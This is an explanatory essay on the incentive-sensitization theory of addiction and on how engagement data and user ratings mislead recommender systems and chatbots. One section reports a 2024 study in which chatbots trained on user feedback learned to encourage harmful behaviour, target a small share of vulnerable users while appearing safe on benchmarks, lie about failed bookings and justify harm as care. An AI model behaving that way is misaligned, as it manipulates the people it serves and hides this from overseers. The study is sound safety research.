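The psychologists Terry Robinson and Kent Berridge published the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction in 1993. The usual explanation at the time was that people start taking drugs for pleasure and keep taking them to avoid withdrawal. Robinson and Berridge (2024) point out in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* that this doesn't explain why people become addicted to cocaine, which causes only weak withdrawal, or why they relapse months or years after withdrawal has ended.

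The explanation relies on incentive salience, the pull that a reward or a cue for it has on a person. A cue with incentive salience grabs attention and draws a person toward it. Neuroscientists call this "wanting", in quotation marks, because it can occur without any conscious desire. Liking is the pleasure a person gets from having the reward.

The theory combines three findings. Repeated, intermittent drug use can make the mesolimbic dopamine system (pathways from the midbrain to areas such as the nucleus accumbens) react more strongly to the drug and its cues. This sensitization happens only in some people, but it can last for years after they stop using the drug. And dopamine produces "wanting" but not liking. So the drug's pull grows, but the pleasure it gives does not. The pull comes in bursts, typically when the person encounters a cue or vividly imagines taking the drug, and stress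 or excitement makes it stronger.

Critics object that many addicted people still enjoy their drugs. Robinson and Berridge accept this, and take some of the blame for the confusion because a figure in their 1993 paper showed liking in decline. Their theory requires only that "wanting" grow out of proportion to liking. In a study they cite, people who developed alcohol use disorder over ten years reported wanting alcohol more and more, while their liking for it stayed high and stable. So a gambler who truthfully says that betting is fun may still crave it much more than the fun would explain.

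"Wanting" may even guide choices that people don't know they are making. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a very low dose of cocaine or another for salt water. They said both buttons gave a placebo and insisted they were trying the two equally, but they pressed the cocaine button more. By the revealed preference test, they preferred the cocaine, although they couldn't tell they were getting any.

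### Liking without dopamine

Many neuroscientists once thought that dopamine produced pleasure. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, tested this by destroying dopamine neurons in rats. Afterwards the rats ignored even food right in front of them, and the researchers had to feed them by tube.

The researchers then ran sugar water into each rat's mouth and watched its face in slow motion. Rats stick out their tongues and lick their paws when they taste something sweet, and gape at something bitter. Twelve rats that never resumed eating showed as many positive reactions to sugar as normal rats, and reacted more to a stronger solution. Eight of them had lost over 98 percent of the dopamine in the neostriatum, and three had lost over 99 percent there and in the nucleus accumbens.

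These expressions appear to be more than brainstem reflexes, which could survive even if the rest of the brain no longer registered pleasure. When Berridge and Robinson paired a taste the rats liked with a drug that made them ill, the rats came to react to the taste with disgust, a change that requires the forebrain. Human studies support the same conclusion. Drugs that suppress dopamine reduce how much people say they want a reward but not how much they like it, and patients with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine, give normal ratings to milkshakes.

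### A sudden craving for salt

A different experiment, reported in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Robinson and Berridge, 2013), tested whether a craving has to come from remembered pleasure. (This Robinson is Mike, not Terry.) Twelve rats learned that when a metal lever slid out of the wall, they would get a squirt of water in the mouth about three times as salty as seawater, and they began to turn away from the lever. A second lever predicted sugar, and a third predicted nothing.

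After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium, a condition the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the salt lever without any salt. The rats went straight to it, sniffed it and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their behavior towards the other two levers didn't change.

The rats had never enjoyed that solution, so they couldn't have been acting on a memory of enjoying it. The brain seems to recalculate a cue's pull each time, using what the animal has learned and its body's current state. But the rats liked the salt when they tasted it again later that day, so the experiment doesn't show "wanting" without liking. The sudden craving was also a good guide to what they needed, which is presumably why animals evolved such cravings.

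### Rats that sought out electric shocks

The clearest evidence for "wanting" without liking comes from *The central amygdala recruits mesocorticolimbic circuitry for pursuit of reward or pain* (Warlow, Naffziger and Berridge, 2020). The researchers used a virus to make neurons in rats' central amygdala respond to laser light. This region helps give things motivational significance. The laser switched on whenever a rat came within two centimeters of a metal rod that gave painful shocks.

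Control rats, whose neurons didn't respond to the light, touched the rod once or twice and then stayed as far away as they could. The stimulated rats touched it an average of five times on the first day, seven on the second and eight on the third. They flinched at each shock just as the controls did, so the shocks apparently still hurt. But they soon came back to hover over the rod, and many chewed it. When the researchers put a barrier in the way, all five rats they tested climbed over it repeatedly. The rats also worked to hear a sound they associated with the shocks.

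The rats do not seem to have put up with the shocks simply because the laser felt good. A pleasant laser should have made them approach other objects too, but when the researchers paired it with a wooden block and with a rod that gave no shocks, neither attracted them. Nguyen and Berridge (2025), in *Wanting what hurts*, repeated the shock experiment and also let the rats turn on the laser by itself. About 40 percent never did, yet they touched the shock rod almost as often as the rats that did. The comparison included only 11 rats that never turned on the laser, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference.

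In Nguyen and Berridge's experiment, the rats' contacts fell to about a fifth of their earlier level or less when the laser was off, then rose again when it came back on, so the rats hadn't come to value being shocked in any lasting way.

Warlow and colleagues also offered rats a choice between sugar and cocaine. Controls chose each about half the time. When the laser came with the sugar, rats chose sugar 87 percent of the time by the fourth day, and when it came with the cocaine, they chose cocaine just as heavily. The experimenters had decided which one each rat would pursue, but an economist who saw only these choices would conclude that some rats preferred sugar and others cocaine.

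These experiments show that extreme "wanting" can occur without liking, but not that it usually does in addiction. The researchers stimulated the amygdala directly, unlike drugs or slot machines. Robinson and Berridge suggest that only a few extreme human cases involve "wanting" something the person doesn't like at all.

### A formula for craving

In *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*, Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009) turn the theory into a formula. In its simplest form, the pull of a cue is

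pull = κr + γV

- r is the value the person has learned to expect from the immediate reward.
- V is the learned value of what comes after it.
- γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future.
- κ (kappa) stands for the person's present bodily state. It is 1 if they are in the same state as when they learned the value, more than 1 if hunger, a drug or sensitization has increased the pull, and less than 1 if they have had enough.

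Suppose a gambler has learned that a bet is worth 2, and ignore what comes after it. In an ordinary state, κ = 1 and the bet's pull is 2. If an advertisement sets off a craving that raises κ to 3, the pull becomes 3 × 2 = 6. The gambler still expects the bet to be worth 2 and will get no more pleasure from it than before.

The salt experiment needs a different version of the formula. If the salt lever has a learned value of −2, multiplying by 3 gives −6, so the rats should have found the lever even more repulsive. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the logarithm of κ when a reward changes from bad to good. With κ = 20, the natural logarithm is about 3, and the pull becomes −2 + 3 = 1. This fits the rats' behavior, but a modeler has to know that the value reversed before choosing this version, so the formula is better at describing the reversal than predicting it.

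The multiplying version did better in another test. Rats learned that one sound came before a second, which came just before sugar. The first sound gave the earliest warning, but the model predicts that sensitization should most increase the pull of the second, because it is closest to the sugar. In rats given repeated doses of amphetamine, neurons in a reward area called the ventral pallidum showed this pattern.

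Zhang and colleagues relate the model to four kinds of utility. Predicted utility is how good someone expects an outcome to be, experienced utility is how good it is when it happens, and remembered utility is how good they recall it being. Decision utility is the weight the outcome has in their choice. A craving can raise decision utility without changing the other three, which is how Berridge and Aldridge explain an addict's relapse.

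This is a serious problem for revealed preference, because a choice reveals only decision utility. Economists can usually assume that the four kinds of utility roughly match, since people tend to choose what they expect to enjoy and often do enjoy it. During a craving, they may differ widely. Becker and Murphy's theory also holds that past use makes further use more attractive, but it treats the increase as a real gain in what the person gets from using.

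### The evidence that addicted people choose

Some theorists argue that addiction is never compulsive. People with addictions can turn down a drug, and often choose when to take it. They may also cut down for a while in response to an incentive or a threat. Contingency management, a treatment that rewards people for testing negative for drugs, relies on this response to incentives. The careful planning that Foddy and Savulescu point to is also hard to reconcile with the idea that an addicted person acts like a machine.

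Most people who try an addictive drug don't become addicted. Robinson and Berridge estimate that 25 to 40 percent of people who try heroin do, and report that under 4 percent of people who receive prescription opioids for pain go on to use them problematically. Many people who misuse drugs in their late teens or twenties stop on their own by their thirties or forties.

Craving depends on what people think they can get. Flight attendants who smoke typically don't start craving a cigarette on a long flight until the plane is close to landing.

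Robinson and Berridge accept nearly all of this. They propose a motivational compulsion, which "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it", and reject Aristotle's model of compulsion, in which a person contributes nothing to what happens, as when a strong wind carries them off. Someone under a motivational compulsion still chooses and may still respond to incentives, but the craving has changed how much weight they give each option.

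The formula helps show how this is possible. Suppose the gambler has learned that a bet is worth 2 tonight and −5 tomorrow, when they will see their bank balance. With γ = 0.9, tomorrow's loss counts as −4.5. Not betting is worth 0, and the gambler does whichever has the stronger pull.

| Situation | Pull of betting | Pull of not betting | What the gambler does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No craving (κ = 1) | 2 − 4.5 = −2.5 | 0 | Doesn't bet |
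| Craving (κ = 3) | 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 | 0 | Bets |
| Craving, and a reward worth 2 for not betting | 1.5 | 2 | Doesn't bet |

In the last row, a modest reward is enough to stop the bet, so the gambler can resist the craving. But the craving still distorts the choice, because without it the gambler would have abstained without a reward. So people's response to incentives doesn't show whether a craving has distorted what they do. In the model, κ applies only to betting and things associated with it, so the craving doesn't also triple the value of the reward for abstaining.

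Zhang and colleagues note that the formula has the same form as quasi-hyperbolic discounting, an economic model in which people give immediate rewards extra weight over all later ones. With κ = 3, tonight's bet counts three times as much as it otherwise would, while tomorrow's loss counts the same. In this example, the gambler knows exactly what the bet will cost and makes it anyway.

A craving that someone can resist once may still be very hard to resist every time. If a person who has quit gets one strong urge a day and has a 95 percent chance of resisting each, their chance of lasting 30 days is 0.95 to the power of 30, or about 21 percent. An observer looking at any one day would still be right to conclude that the person could have resisted.

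Choice theorists have a good answer to this. Someone who loved betting and valued tonight's bet at 6 would behave exactly like the craving gambler in the table. They would bet unless someone offered a reward for not betting, and would probably bet again within a month of quitting. If the two behave alike, the word "compulsion" may add only sympathy. Robinson and Berridge therefore need evidence beyond the choices themselves that the craving no longer matches the value the person expects. The animal experiments provide such evidence for rats, but for people it comes mainly from self-reports and brain scans.

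People who quit on their own pose a similar problem for the theory. Robinson and Berridge suggest that many of them were never strongly sensitized, which may well be true. But if researchers could tell who was sensitized only by seeing who failed to quit, no number of successful quitters could count against the theory. Researchers need an independent sign of sensitization, such as an unusually strong brain response to drug cues.

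Robinson and Berridge also compare addiction to starvation, which can make people obsess over food until they find it almost irresistible. But most starving people fully endorse their desire to eat, and a friend who gave them food would be doing what they wanted. So a person can find something almost irresistible and also prefer it on reflection.

### How well the theory fits people and gambling

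Craving predicts what people do. A meta-analysis that Robinson and Berridge cite found that each one-unit increase in measures of cues and craving more than doubled the odds of later drug use or relapse. But a strong preference would presumably predict use as well, so this finding gives the theory only limited support.

Patients with Parkinson's disease provide more direct evidence. Those who take no medication are less likely than other people to have behavioral addictions. But up to 45 percent of those who take drugs that directly stimulate dopamine receptors may develop strong new urges, which sometimes turn into compulsive gambling, shopping or sex. Some patients also crave L-dopa, another Parkinson's medication, and take far more than their doctors prescribe, although they don't necessarily like it more than other patients do. If someone begins to gamble compulsively after starting a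 medication, it would be odd to infer that they prefer to gamble.

Brain scans show that compulsive gamblers react unusually strongly to gambling cues. Uncertainty also seems to increase "wanting". Rats are more attracted to a cue that comes before food half the time than to one that always does, even though the uncertain cue is a worse predictor of food. Slot machines offer similarly uncertain rewards. *When cues take the wheel* (2026) treats gambling disorder, binge eating and alcohol use disorder as conditions in which cues can become strong enough to impair control.

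Robinson and Berridge designed their theory for drugs, however, so applying it to gambling is an extension. They now believe that some people may become sensitized through gambling alone. Animal research provides little evidence on this so far, because most laboratory "gambling tasks" for animals test how they choose between uncertain rewards, and real gambling involves much more. There is also some reason to expect a weaker effect with gambling than with drugs. *Alcohol Cues Invigorate Aversion‐Resistant Alcohol Drinking* (2026) reports that alcohol cues increased the drinking of alcohol made bitter with quinine, and hypothesizes that cues for addictive drugs have a stronger effect of this kind than cues for other rewards.

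Even for drugs, the evidence is uneven. *Can the incentive-sensitization theory of addiction incorporate addiction to opioid drugs?* (2026) concludes that opioid cues can cause strong brain reactions and cravings, but finds less evidence of this than for stimulants such as cocaine. *Implementations of Sign- and Goal-Tracking Behavior in Humans* reviews 48 studies of whether people, like rats, are drawn to cues as well as to the rewards they predict. It finds that some people are, but that the studies are hard to compare because they used different methods and inconsistent terms.

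Rival theories attribute addiction partly to too little dopamine activity rather than too much. Some brain scans of addicted people show fewer dopamine receptors of one type, which would fit a loss of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may cause this shortage, and that some studies don't find it. They add that even people with fewer receptors often react strongly to drug cues.

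Recent reviews tend to treat "wanting" as one part of addiction. *Temporal Dynamics of Reward Dysfunction in Psychiatric Disorders* (2026) combines it with habit and the relief of distress. *Frustration brake failure hypothesis of substance use disorders* (2026) calls Robinson and Berridge's theory useful but incomplete, because it focuses on what increases motivation and neglects what normally restrains it. Robinson and Berridge don't deny that these factors contribute, but they think sensitized "wanting" best explains why some people become compulsively addicted.

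*Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) presents a more skeptical view of how often wanting and liking separate. On this view, people normally want things because they find them rewarding, and the exceptions often involve artificial interference with dopamine, such as an experiment or stimulant addiction. Parkinson's medication would be another example. It is less clear whether a betting app interferes with dopamine in a similar way.

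### Treating the 1 a.m. request as a preference

If the choice theorists are right, the user's request for a betting site is good evidence that they prefer, on balance, to bet at that moment. The assistant might still refuse because of the January exclusion or the likely harm. But it couldn't say that craving had distorted the user's choice, just as it couldn't say this about someone who stayed up late to finish a novel.

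If sensitized "wanting" explains the request, the request shows how strongly betting attracts the user right now, but not that they expect to enjoy the bet or think it worth the money. The attraction rises and falls with cues and moods, so it may be much weaker by the next morning. Recommender systems trained on clicks have the same difficulty, because people may click on things they neither enjoy nor value.

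The user may also be trying to stop feeling miserable. In that case they do prefer relief, but a bet is only one way to get it, as Watson's example of cold showers suggests.

The evidence doesn't justify discounting every strong desire. A hungry person who asks where to find a pizza is also responding to incentive salience, and will probably enjoy the pizza. A history of trying to stop makes it more likely that the strength of a person's craving doesn't match how much they expect to value what they crave. The user at 1 a.m. has such a history, so the assistant should treat their request as weaker evidence of a preference than the same request from someone who bets on the Grand National once a year.

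That still doesn't show that the user disowns the craving. Incentive salience acts on first-order desires, and Frankfurt's willing addict could be just as sensitized as the unwilling one. The theory gives an assistant a reason to doubt that the user will be glad they bet, but the assistant has to rely on what the user said in January and says now to learn whether they want the craving to move them.

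## What AI systems learn from engagement data

An assistant can ask a user whether they want a craving to move them, but many systems that learn from people rely on engagement signals instead, such as clicks, session length and return visits. If people can feel strongly drawn to things they neither enjoy nor value, some of these signals come from cravings they disown, and a system trained on the signals will get better at feeding those cravings.

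### From a late-night video to a training signal

Suppose someone who is trying to stop gambling opens a video app at 1 a.m. and watches a 40-second clip of a slot machine paying out. The app logs that they watched to the end and then watched another. The company later uses this log, along with millions of others, to train a model that predicts how long each user will watch each video. The model then predicts that this user and people with similar histories will watch slot machine clips for longer. The app ranks videos by predicted viewing time, so a slot machine clip appears nearer the top the next night. If the user watches that one too, the company has another training example.

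When a company chooses to maximize viewing time, a user's craving for gambling videos counts as approval, because a longer view is a better result whatever caused it. This happens even if nobody at the company believes the user approves of the videos.

Real systems combine several signals. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that Twitter's algorithm in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including whether a user would reply to a tweet or linger on it for at least two minutes. Replying is more deliberate than lingering, which people can do without noticing. The data loses more meaning as it moves through a company. In an example from Edelman and colleagues, a user's desire for meaningful connection becomes engagement metrics for the recommender system, then "daily active users" for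 the company and quarterly revenue for the market.

### A model with an impulsive and a reflective system

A party guest eats nearly all the potato chips in the bowl. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping that someone will take it away. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, use this example to explain how online platforms misread their users. In their model, the company running the platform only wants to make its users happy, so any harm comes from misreading behavior and not from greed.

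The model divides each user into two decision-makers. System 1 is impulsive and reacts only to the item in front of it. System 2 thinks ahead and decides whether to open the app. After each item, system 1 makes the user continue to the next with probability p, which the paper calls the content's "moreishness". System 2 can leave only when system 1 isn't active.

If impulse alone kept the user going, they would see one item for certain, a second with probability p, a third with probability p², and so on. The average run would be

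1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p)

This comes to 2 items when p = 0.5 and 10 items when p = 0.9. The formula doesn't include the value of the items, so the run is just as long whether they are valuable or worthless.

The full model also includes what system 2 gets out of the session:

- v is the average value to system 2 of an item it still wants.
- W is what the user could have gained by spending the same time elsewhere.
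- q is the probability, after each item, that system 2 wants another. On average it wants 1/(1 − q) items.

After system 2 has had enough, further items are worth nothing to it, but system 1 keeps the user there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. This is one fewer than in the simple run because system 1 may already be inactive when system 2 wants to leave. For a user who opens the app,

average session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

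average net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The table uses the invented values v = 3, W = 1 and q = 0.5, so system 2 wants an average of two items in every case.

| Moreishness p | Average session | Net benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 items | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 items | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 items | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 items | 0 |
| 0.9 | None, because a visit would be worth −5 and the user stays away | 0 |

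If a company kept making its content more moreish, a user's sessions would triple in length, which would look like a great success, and then the user would suddenly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues call this going "cold turkey". They prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions gives the user no net benefit.

If the company instead improves its content so that p = 0 and q = 0.8, sessions still last 5 items on average, but the net benefit is 10 rather than 1. The company can't distinguish these cases by average session length. It also can't solve the problem by making everything less tempting, because content that appeals to impulse may also be more valuable. The paper likens the first case to chips and the second to salad, which a host can safely keep refilling.

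Kleinberg and colleagues treat the preferences of system 2, the reflective system, as the person's actual preferences. Philosophers such as Friedman would object that reflection doesn't automatically have that authority. But even someone who gave the impulsive system equal weight would need to know how much of a session each system caused, and they can't learn that from session length.

The model also fits overeating better than addiction. System 2 controls every decision to visit, so no user in the model keeps returning to an app they expect to make them worse off. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that moreishness leaves out how past use changes later desires, which Becker and Murphy represent with a stock of past consumption.

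### Estimating unwanted use

In *Digital Addiction* (2021), Allcott, Gentzkow and Song estimated how much social media use people would rather avoid. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook and Instagram ads in 2020. Participants installed an app that recorded the time they spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers then randomly assigned two treatments.

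One group received $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. They used the apps 56 minutes a day less, a 39 percent reduction. In the three weeks after the payments ended, they still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the control group, and in the next three weeks, 12 minutes less. This suggests that using the apps less makes it easier to keep using them less.

The other treatment let people set daily time limits for each app. A new limit took effect the next day, and in most cases people couldn't immediately override it. Setting limits was optional, but average use still fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent, over 12 weeks. Until the final weeks, 78 percent of the group kept limits that restricted their use. Far fewer betting customers set deposit limits, though the phone study's surveys guided people through choosing theirs. On average, participants were willing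 to give up $4.20 for three more weeks with the tool.

Allcott and colleagues put these results into an economic model that includes habit formation. They estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of use, or 48 minutes a day. They define a self-control problem as using the apps more than one would have chosen in advance. Someone can plan to spend 20 minutes on Instagram, spend an hour and not mind, so this isn't quite the same as disowning a desire. Setting a limit that is hard to override is better evidence that a person disowns the desire, much like the January exclusion.

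The effect also varies widely around the average. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026), a policy brief about the same experiment, reports that self-control problems add less than 10 minutes a day for 22 percent of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13 percent. If a company trains its system on total minutes, people in the second group will have a disproportionate influence on what it learns, and the data won't show which of their minutes they would have preferred to spend elsewhere.

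The brief also warns against concluding that social media makes its users worse off overall. The estimated loss from self-control problems was $4.62 per person over three weeks, and people can use a product too much and still benefit greatly from it. The payments improved an index of well-being by only 0.09 standard deviations, mostly through better concentration. The participants volunteered for the study early in the pandemic, before short videos became so common, so the 31 percent figure may not describe current apps well.

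### Engagement and stated preferences

Milli and colleagues compared engagement with what people say they want to see. In February 2023, they collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 Twitter users: the first ten that the engagement algorithm would have shown the user, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. Participants saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one.

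Participants rated the tweets chosen by Twitter's algorithm slightly higher overall than recent tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, so engagement data did carry a little information about what people wanted. But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the recent ones. The political tweets it picked were much angrier and made readers angrier too. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm increased the time people spent on the platform.

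The researchers also simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They scored each tweet 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets. This feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety than the engagement feed. But the researchers had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of which the engagement algorithm had selected.

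Later studies support the finding that engagement and stated wishes diverge. Stanford HAI's *Your For You Algorithm Disagrees with You* describes a study of X (formerly Twitter) in which the feed drifted further from users' stated values as the algorithm got better at reading their behavior. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, attribute the misalignment to tensions between values in engagement itself. This would make sense if users act on desires that conflict with what they say they care about.

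Field experiments confirm that algorithms increase use. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned X users to an algorithmic or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and found that switching to the algorithmic feed raised engagement. *For you vs. for everyone* (2025) followed 88 TikTok users through a week with their usual feed and then a week with a less personalized one. In the second week they used TikTok less often and for less time, and reported more self-regulation, but enjoyed it less. The study had no control group, so something other than the feed may explain these changes. Still, the loss of enjoyment is a reason not to assume that personalization only exploits cravings.

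*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* (2022) describes an experiment on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, that also had mixed results. Researchers paid some participants to turn off personalization for four weeks and others to stop using the app. Those who turned off personalization used Douyin less afterwards and said they worked or studied more efficiently. Those who stopped using the app showed no significant change in later use, and their mental health got worse. Changing what the algorithm responds to may therefore help some people more than keeping them away from the app.

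### Chatbots trained on user feedback

A chatbot's developer can ask users to rate each reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which is a more deliberate signal than viewing time. But a person with a craving can deliberately approve of a reply that feeds it. The user who asks for a casino at 1 a.m. may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that names one, and may give a refusal a thumbs-down that they would want to take back by noon.

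In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns from such ratings. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the chatbot to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst-rated.

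In one setting, simulated users told the chatbot, acting as a therapist, that they badly wanted to do something harmful, such as abuse drugs. They gave good ratings to replies that supported the desire. The chatbot behaved almost entirely appropriately at first, but within a few rounds it learned to encourage these users and sometimes advised them on how to go ahead.

In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. The chatbot learned to leave out the negative consequences, because users who went ahead had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. Williams and colleagues admit that this setup is unrealistic.

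They then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only some users reward harmful encouragement, those whose descriptions suggested they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up just 2 percent of the population, the chatbot learned to identify and encourage them while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A developer who looked at average behavior could easily miss this. The trained models often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

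Williams and colleagues tried two main remedies. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up as much as 75 percent of the data. It also improved the models' scores on the standard tests, which could give developers false confidence. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. But in one where the chatbot had learned to lie about failed travel bookings, the chatbot trained on filtered data learned to talk users out of their trips instead.

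The researchers also let one of the trained chatbots write out its reasoning before it replied. In that reasoning, the chatbot nearly always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. An assistant trained this way might therefore describe feeding a craving as kindness, or as respect for what the user wants.

The researchers simulated all the users in this study and designed some of them to reward bad advice, so the results can't show how many real people would do so. The results also come from small models that are now old, although the same problems appeared in several versions of Google's Gemma 2. The 2 percent result is still worrying because it suggests that a few such users could be enough to cause these problems. Two percent of the people who talk to a chatbot about drinking or gambling could plausibly reward it for telling them to go ahead.

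### OpenAI's measures of success

In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too agreeable. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) says the model sometimes told people what sounded nice instead of what would help. The company changed how it used feedback and began working on better measures of long-term usefulness, beyond whether users liked a reply in the moment. The statement doesn't explain exactly how feedback had contributed to the problem, but the company's response fits the concern that immediate approval can be a poor guide to what helps people.

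In the same statement, OpenAI says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks. It says it cares more about whether people did what they came to do, and that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. But it also tracks whether users return "daily, weekly, or monthly", and treats a return as a sign that ChatGPT was useful enough to come back to.

Kleinberg and colleagues recommend looking at how many people choose to visit, and how often, because in their model only system 2, the user's deliberate side, makes that choice. If sessions get longer while fewer people come back, the content is probably moreish (hard to stop consuming) and not very valuable.

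The argument is weaker for compulsive users, whose impulses may also control the decision to open the app. More than 70 percent of the participants in the phone experiment said they often or always checked their phones as soon as they woke, and probably few of them weighed the benefits first. Suppose a company compares two versions of a chatbot with 1,000 users each. With version A, 600 people return every week, all gladly, while with version B, 560 return gladly and 80 more return but wish they could stop. Version B wins on return rate, 640 to 600, even though it satisfies fewer people. Companion apps designed to keep users from leaving when they say goodbye could gain in the same way.

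OpenAI also announced reminders that suggest a break during long sessions, which could help somewhat. *Can't Stop* (2026), a study of short-video apps, found that a simple pop-up got people to stop scrolling sooner than vibrations or visual changes did, and that it helped people with low self-control most. But the pop-up quickly lost its influence if people ignored it.

Breaks can also help a company learn whether users want to keep going. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that a break makes little difference to someone who still wants to continue, but gives someone who is merely hooked a chance to leave. If many users quit as soon as a break reminder appears, the company has evidence that they had stayed longer than they wanted.

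### Asking users what they want

The most direct remedy is to survey people about how satisfied they are with the time they spent. Surveys produce far less data than behavior does, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly to learn when engagement is a good guide to what people value. If satisfaction rises with session length and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and hard to stop consuming.

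A company could also ask people how many videos they had wanted to watch. If they wanted two on average and watched five, the three extra videos imply that p/(1 − p) = 3, so p = 0.75. But the company shouldn't simply minimize regret, because someone who never opens the app has nothing to regret but may miss things they would have valued.

Delayed ratings deal better with cravings that pass. A person who liked getting the name of a casino at 1 a.m. can rate the same reply again the next day, after checking their bank balance. But an assistant can also improve later ratings by changing the person, as Alice's assistant does in the example from Carroll and colleagues. Waiting a day instead of a minute would catch many regrets, but waiting a year would give the assistant much more time to influence the person's standards.

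A third approach is to let people state their goals in advance. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes feeds that rank posts from a user's own timeline by the values that user cares about most. *SwitchTube* (2026) studies interfaces that adapt to the commitment a user has chosen. In the study, 46 people tried three versions of a mobile app for watching YouTube, each for a week. The paper examines whether such a commitment can hold if the user can easily switch back to a more tempting version. GAMSTOP avoids this problem by not letting people end their exclusion early, but that rule would be severe for a video app.

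A user's goals can also be bad. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained on the initial preferences of a user called Charlie, who endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking. The chatbot would keep encouraging those ways of thinking, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

One large experiment suggests that companies worried about losing users can move away from engagement with only a small loss in use. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 people for up to six months. Active time fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. Participants reported slightly fewer positive experiences. The algorithms promoted constructive or informative posts and did not follow users' own stated goals, so the experiment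 doesn't show that people would be happier with feeds they had designed for themselves.

A more basic objection is that what people say they want is biased too. They may ask for serious journalism because it sounds respectable, then ignore it. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults in the United States designed news feeds for imaginary people. The participants tended to think that engagement metrics persist because they suit platforms' incentives, not because they reflect users' values. This may be correct, but it is also convenient for users to believe. Designing a feed for someone else may reduce the pressure to look good, but it also reveals less about what participants want for themselves.

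Milli and colleagues found a clearer bias in their stated-preference feed, which was less partisan mainly because it removed tweets from the other political side. It reduced hostility towards the reader's own side but left about as much hostility towards the other. People apparently wanted some of the hostility. They are also imperfect judges of their future behavior. The control group in the phone experiment repeatedly underestimated its future use, though only by about 4 percent, even after the researchers had reminded people of their recent use.

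These biases are a good reason not to replace engagement data with surveys altogether, but surveys are still less misleading about cravings. Each time someone gives in to a craving they wish they didn't have, engagement data counts it as approval, while a survey gives them a chance to object. Milli and colleagues describe an earlier method that uses passive engagement only to the extent that it is consistent with stated preferences and helps predict them. A chatbot developer could do something similar with ratings. If people who had asked for help to stop gambling usually regretted the next day that the chatbot had given them the name of a casino, the developer could stop treating their late-night thumbs-up as a reason to give that answer more often. Someone would still have to decide that the next day's judgment should count for more, and the ratings alone can't justify that decision.

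## Does it matter that a product was built to produce the craving?

A recommender system can learn to reinforce a craving that nobody intended to create. The makers of slot machines and some video games are harder to excuse, because they deliberately choose features that keep people playing. If a user's desire to bet comes partly from such a design, perhaps an assistant should give that desire less weight. That depends on how the designs work and on whether a desire counts for less because someone profited from causing it.

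### The parts of a compulsion loop

A compulsion loop is a designed cycle of cue, action and uncertain reward that prompts a person to repeat it. Most also give the person a reason to come back later.

| Part of the loop | Slot machine | Paid loot box | Video feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cue | Lights and sounds | A rare item on display in the game's shop | A notification |
| Action | Press a button | Buy a box and open it | Swipe |
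| Uncertain reward | A payout or nothing | A rare item or a common one | A wonderful video or a dull one |
| Reason to return | Losses to win back | An offer that ends on Sunday | A streak that ends if the user misses a day |

The reward often follows a variable-ratio schedule, meaning it comes after a number of actions that varies around an average. For example, each press of a slot machine has the same chance of winning, so someone who has just lost 50 times is no closer to a win than someone who has just sat down, and there is never an obvious point to stop.

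Madden, Dake and colleagues (2005), in *Labor Supply and Consumption of Food in a Closed Economy*, compared fixed and random schedules in four pigeons that pecked for their food. When food took few pecks, it made little difference whether the number was fixed or random. When it took an average of about 200 pecks or more, the pigeons worked considerably harder, and ate more, if the number was random. Uncertainty may therefore matter most when the reward is small for the effort. The finding may not carry over from hungry pigeons to gamblers, but slot machines also give a poor return.

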